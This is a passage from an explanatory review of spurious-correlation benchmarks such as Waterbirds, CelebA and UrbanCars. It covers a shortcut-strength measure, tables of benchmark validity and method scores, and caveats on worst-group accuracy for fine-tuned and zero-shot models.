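K = log [P(labels of the worst test group | its images, reweighted model) / P(the same labels | the same images, ERM model)].

If the reweighted model gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gives it 0.4, the log ratio for that image is log 2, or about 0.69. The published values are presumably averages over images, not sums, because they are so small. If so, Waterbirds' K of 1.32 means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label a probability 3.7 times as high as the ERM model does.

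K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the datasets. It rose as they strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell as they added noise to the backgrounds or made them grey. Adding noise to the birds raised K because the background then became more useful. Computing K with group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

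A dataset could have a high K without a shortcut, because weighting by group size also helps with rare labels. This effect seems small at the Waterbirds group sizes, since K is only 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants.

### Which benchmarks passed

The agreement column in the table shows how much a benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks falls for each unit of difference in K. A higher number is better. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds.

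| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's group accuracies | Spread across methods | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 points | 5.3 points | 0.41 | Passes |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | Passes |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | Passes |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | Passes |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Passes |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | Passes |
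| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Passes |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | Fails on agreement |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | Fails on agreement |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | Fails all three |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | not given | not given | Not classified |

The method correctly fails Animals vs. Plants, which has no usable shortcut, and gives Waterbirds and its copy the same K. But the passing thresholds are a matter of judgement. MetaShift passes the second requirement with a spread of 3.0 points, while ImageNetBG, which tests whether models rely on image backgrounds, fails it with 2.2.

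Two of the failures are less informative than they look. ImageNetBG had no background labels in this study, so its groups were its nine classes, and a model could have relied on backgrounds without any class having obviously worse accuracy. For MultiNLI, the agreement test compares a text benchmark with image benchmarks, but Bell and colleagues note that K depends on the model and that values from an image network and a language model aren't comparable. The same objection applies to CivilComments' passing result.

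Their approach needs group labels throughout, for both the measures of spread and the reweighted model. They also point out that a few outliers can distort a standard deviation, and that methods might get similar scores because they are all equally bad.

CelebA passes all three requirements, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it for benchmarking. Its gender attribute records whether an annotator judged a face to be male or female, and they say that linking hair colour to this binary reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Waterbirds, UrbanCars and the SpuCo datasets don't raise this problem.

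### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should compute its K, find the benchmark with the closest K and use the method that did best there. They tried this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. The table compares this approach with always using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with always using ReSample, a resampling method with the best average over the benchmarks that passed. Dollar Street is a collection of household photographs whose groups are world regions.

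| Dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
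| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

The closest benchmark gave the best choice on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. But the gains are small, and on MetaShift the chosen method scored almost 8 points lower than ReSample. Averaged over all eight datasets, ReSample did slightly better. These results don't show that matching benchmarks by K beats using one reliable method everywhere, though the idea is sensible.

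### Changes inside a group

A benchmark can pass every check and still ignore variation within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested this on CelebA by selecting the blond men so that none wore glasses in the training set and all wore them in the test set.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA | After the change |
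|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| The paper's own method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE's score fell by 34.7 percentage points, and the other three existing methods' scores fell by between 29 and 30. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the new scores are imprecise. Accuracy on a group of 20 would have a standard error of about 11 points, and PDE's results also had a spread of 11.2 points across three seeds. But a drop of about 30 points is hard to explain by chance alone.

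The cause is less clear. Removing blond men with glasses from the training set created a new shortcut, because every remaining man with glasses had non-blond hair. Glasses might also make hair colour harder for any model to judge. Scoring the original models on the same photographs would separate these explanations. Either way, 91% accuracy on blond men is weak evidence of accuracy on kinds of blond men missing from the training set.

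A builder can check for this by labelling one or two further attributes, such as glasses or species, in the smallest groups and reporting accuracy for each value. The samples will usually be too small for precise estimates, but a difference of 30 percentage points should be visible.

### What a higher worst-group accuracy can cost

A model can raise its worst-group accuracy by predicting the rare label more often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model detects 60% of the ill patients and clears 98% of the healthy ones, so it flags 60 ill and 18 healthy patients, for a precision of 77%. A second model detects 85% of the ill patients and clears 88% of the healthy ones, so it flags 85 ill and 108 healthy patients. If ill and healthy patients are the two groups, worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, but precision falls to 44%.

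Yang and colleagues found this trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, although average accuracy over equally weighted groups rose with worst-group accuracy. They call the trade-off fundamental, but a correlation across existing models can't establish that. A model that better separates ill from healthy patients could improve both worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Still, anyone choosing between models for screening should also compare their precision, calculated for the proportion of ill patients expected in use.

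Worst-group accuracy also doesn't show which examples a model declines to answer. Sahoo and colleagues let their three models abstain when the margin was small, aiming to answer 80% of images. On Waterbirds, the share of images answered was 13 to 22 points lower in the least-answered group than overall. A model could have a low error rate on its worst group because it skips most of that group. Replacing the margin with the highest class score reduced these gaps to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On NICO++, the same change raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points, so the evaluator has to check both the gap in answer rates and the error rate on their own data.

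### How well the benchmarks still separate models

Joshi and colleagues compared ERM with eight other methods on five benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin at the highest score, assuming the smallest test group has the lowest accuracy.

| Benchmark | ERM | Eight other methods | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.1% | 83.1% to 91.6% | 2.1 points |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 78.9% to 91.0% | 4.2 points |
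| UrbanCars | 56.8% | 68.3% to 84.3% | 6.4 points |
| SpuCoAnimals | 39.0% | 57.4% to 70.1% | 4.0 points |
| SpuCoSun | 29.3% | 55.8% to 69.9% | 5.7 points |

Waterbirds and CelebA leave little room for improvement. On Waterbirds, the best three methods are within 1.3 points of each other. The three landbird species mislabelled as waterbirds make up nearly 7% of the waterbirds-on-land group, so a model that recognized them correctly could score at most about 93% on that group. ERM on the largest DINOv2 model already scores 92.8%. UrbanCars and the SpuCo datasets leave more room for improvement.

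The results are different for *zero-shot* classification, in which a model matches images with text descriptions without any training on the benchmark. Sarridis and colleagues studied 194 such models and identified seven that no other model beats on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars together. The worst-group accuracies of these seven differ little on CelebA (85.8% to 89.2%) but widely on UrbanCars (48.8% to 86.4%).

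Results also differed with the training data on UrbanCars, but hardly at all on CelebA. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of web images, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, and models trained on a less filtered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. On CelebA, the two averages were 78.0% and 77.7%. Larger models did better on CelebA but not on UrbanCars, where the rank correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.05.

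A wide spread on UrbanCars could come from something other than reliance on the background or the second object. The text descriptions define an urban car as a compact, sports car or sedan, and a country car as a truck, jeep or pickup, so some models may separate the two classes differently. Pairs of images that differ only in the background or the second object would show how much of the spread comes from these shortcuts.

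Waterbirds still exposes failures in some zero-shot models. Sahoo and colleagues found that even when OpenAI's CLIP could skip about a fifth of the images, it misclassified 28.1% of those it answered in its worst group. In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that in a larger CLIP model's representations, landbirds on water were on average closer to the description "a photo of a waterbird" than waterbirds on land were.

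### What counts as a minority group after pretraining

Waterbirds on land are a minority group because only 56 of them appear in the Waterbirds training set. A zero-shot model is not trained on that set, so it is influenced instead by how often similar birds appeared on land in its pretraining data, which may contain billions of web images that nobody has labelled by background. Ducks on water probably outnumber ducks on land there too, but the ratio is unlikely to be 95 to 5.

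The group with the lowest accuracy may therefore not be the one the benchmark's designers had in mind. Most of the seven leading zero-shot models' worst-group scores on CelebA can't be accuracies on the 180 blond men. For example, no whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives 89.2%. These models apparently do worst on a larger group, perhaps because of how they separate blond from brown hair.

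Pretraining also affects benchmark results. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of different sizes by ERM. On Waterbirds, large pretrained networks had about 18% lower worst-group error than small ones, but networks trained from scratch didn't improve with size. On CelebA, size made little difference even with pretraining. Yang and colleagues got consistent gains in worst-group accuracy by pretraining on larger image collections. A high Waterbirds score may therefore depend more on what a network learned about birds during pretraining than on how a method handles the correlation, so comparisons between methods should start from the same pretrained network.

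The pretraining data may even include the test images. SpuCoAnimals takes its photographs from ImageNet, so Joshi and colleagues used a network pretrained with CLIP rather than on ImageNet. This avoids the known overlap with ImageNet, but CLIP's 400 million web images could contain some of the same photographs.

For a pretrained model, an evaluator should score every group without assuming which is the minority, and use matched pairs to test whether the attribute changes the model's predictions. The adjusted average also needs different weights, because the group proportions in the benchmark's training set don't describe the data a zero-shot model was trained on.
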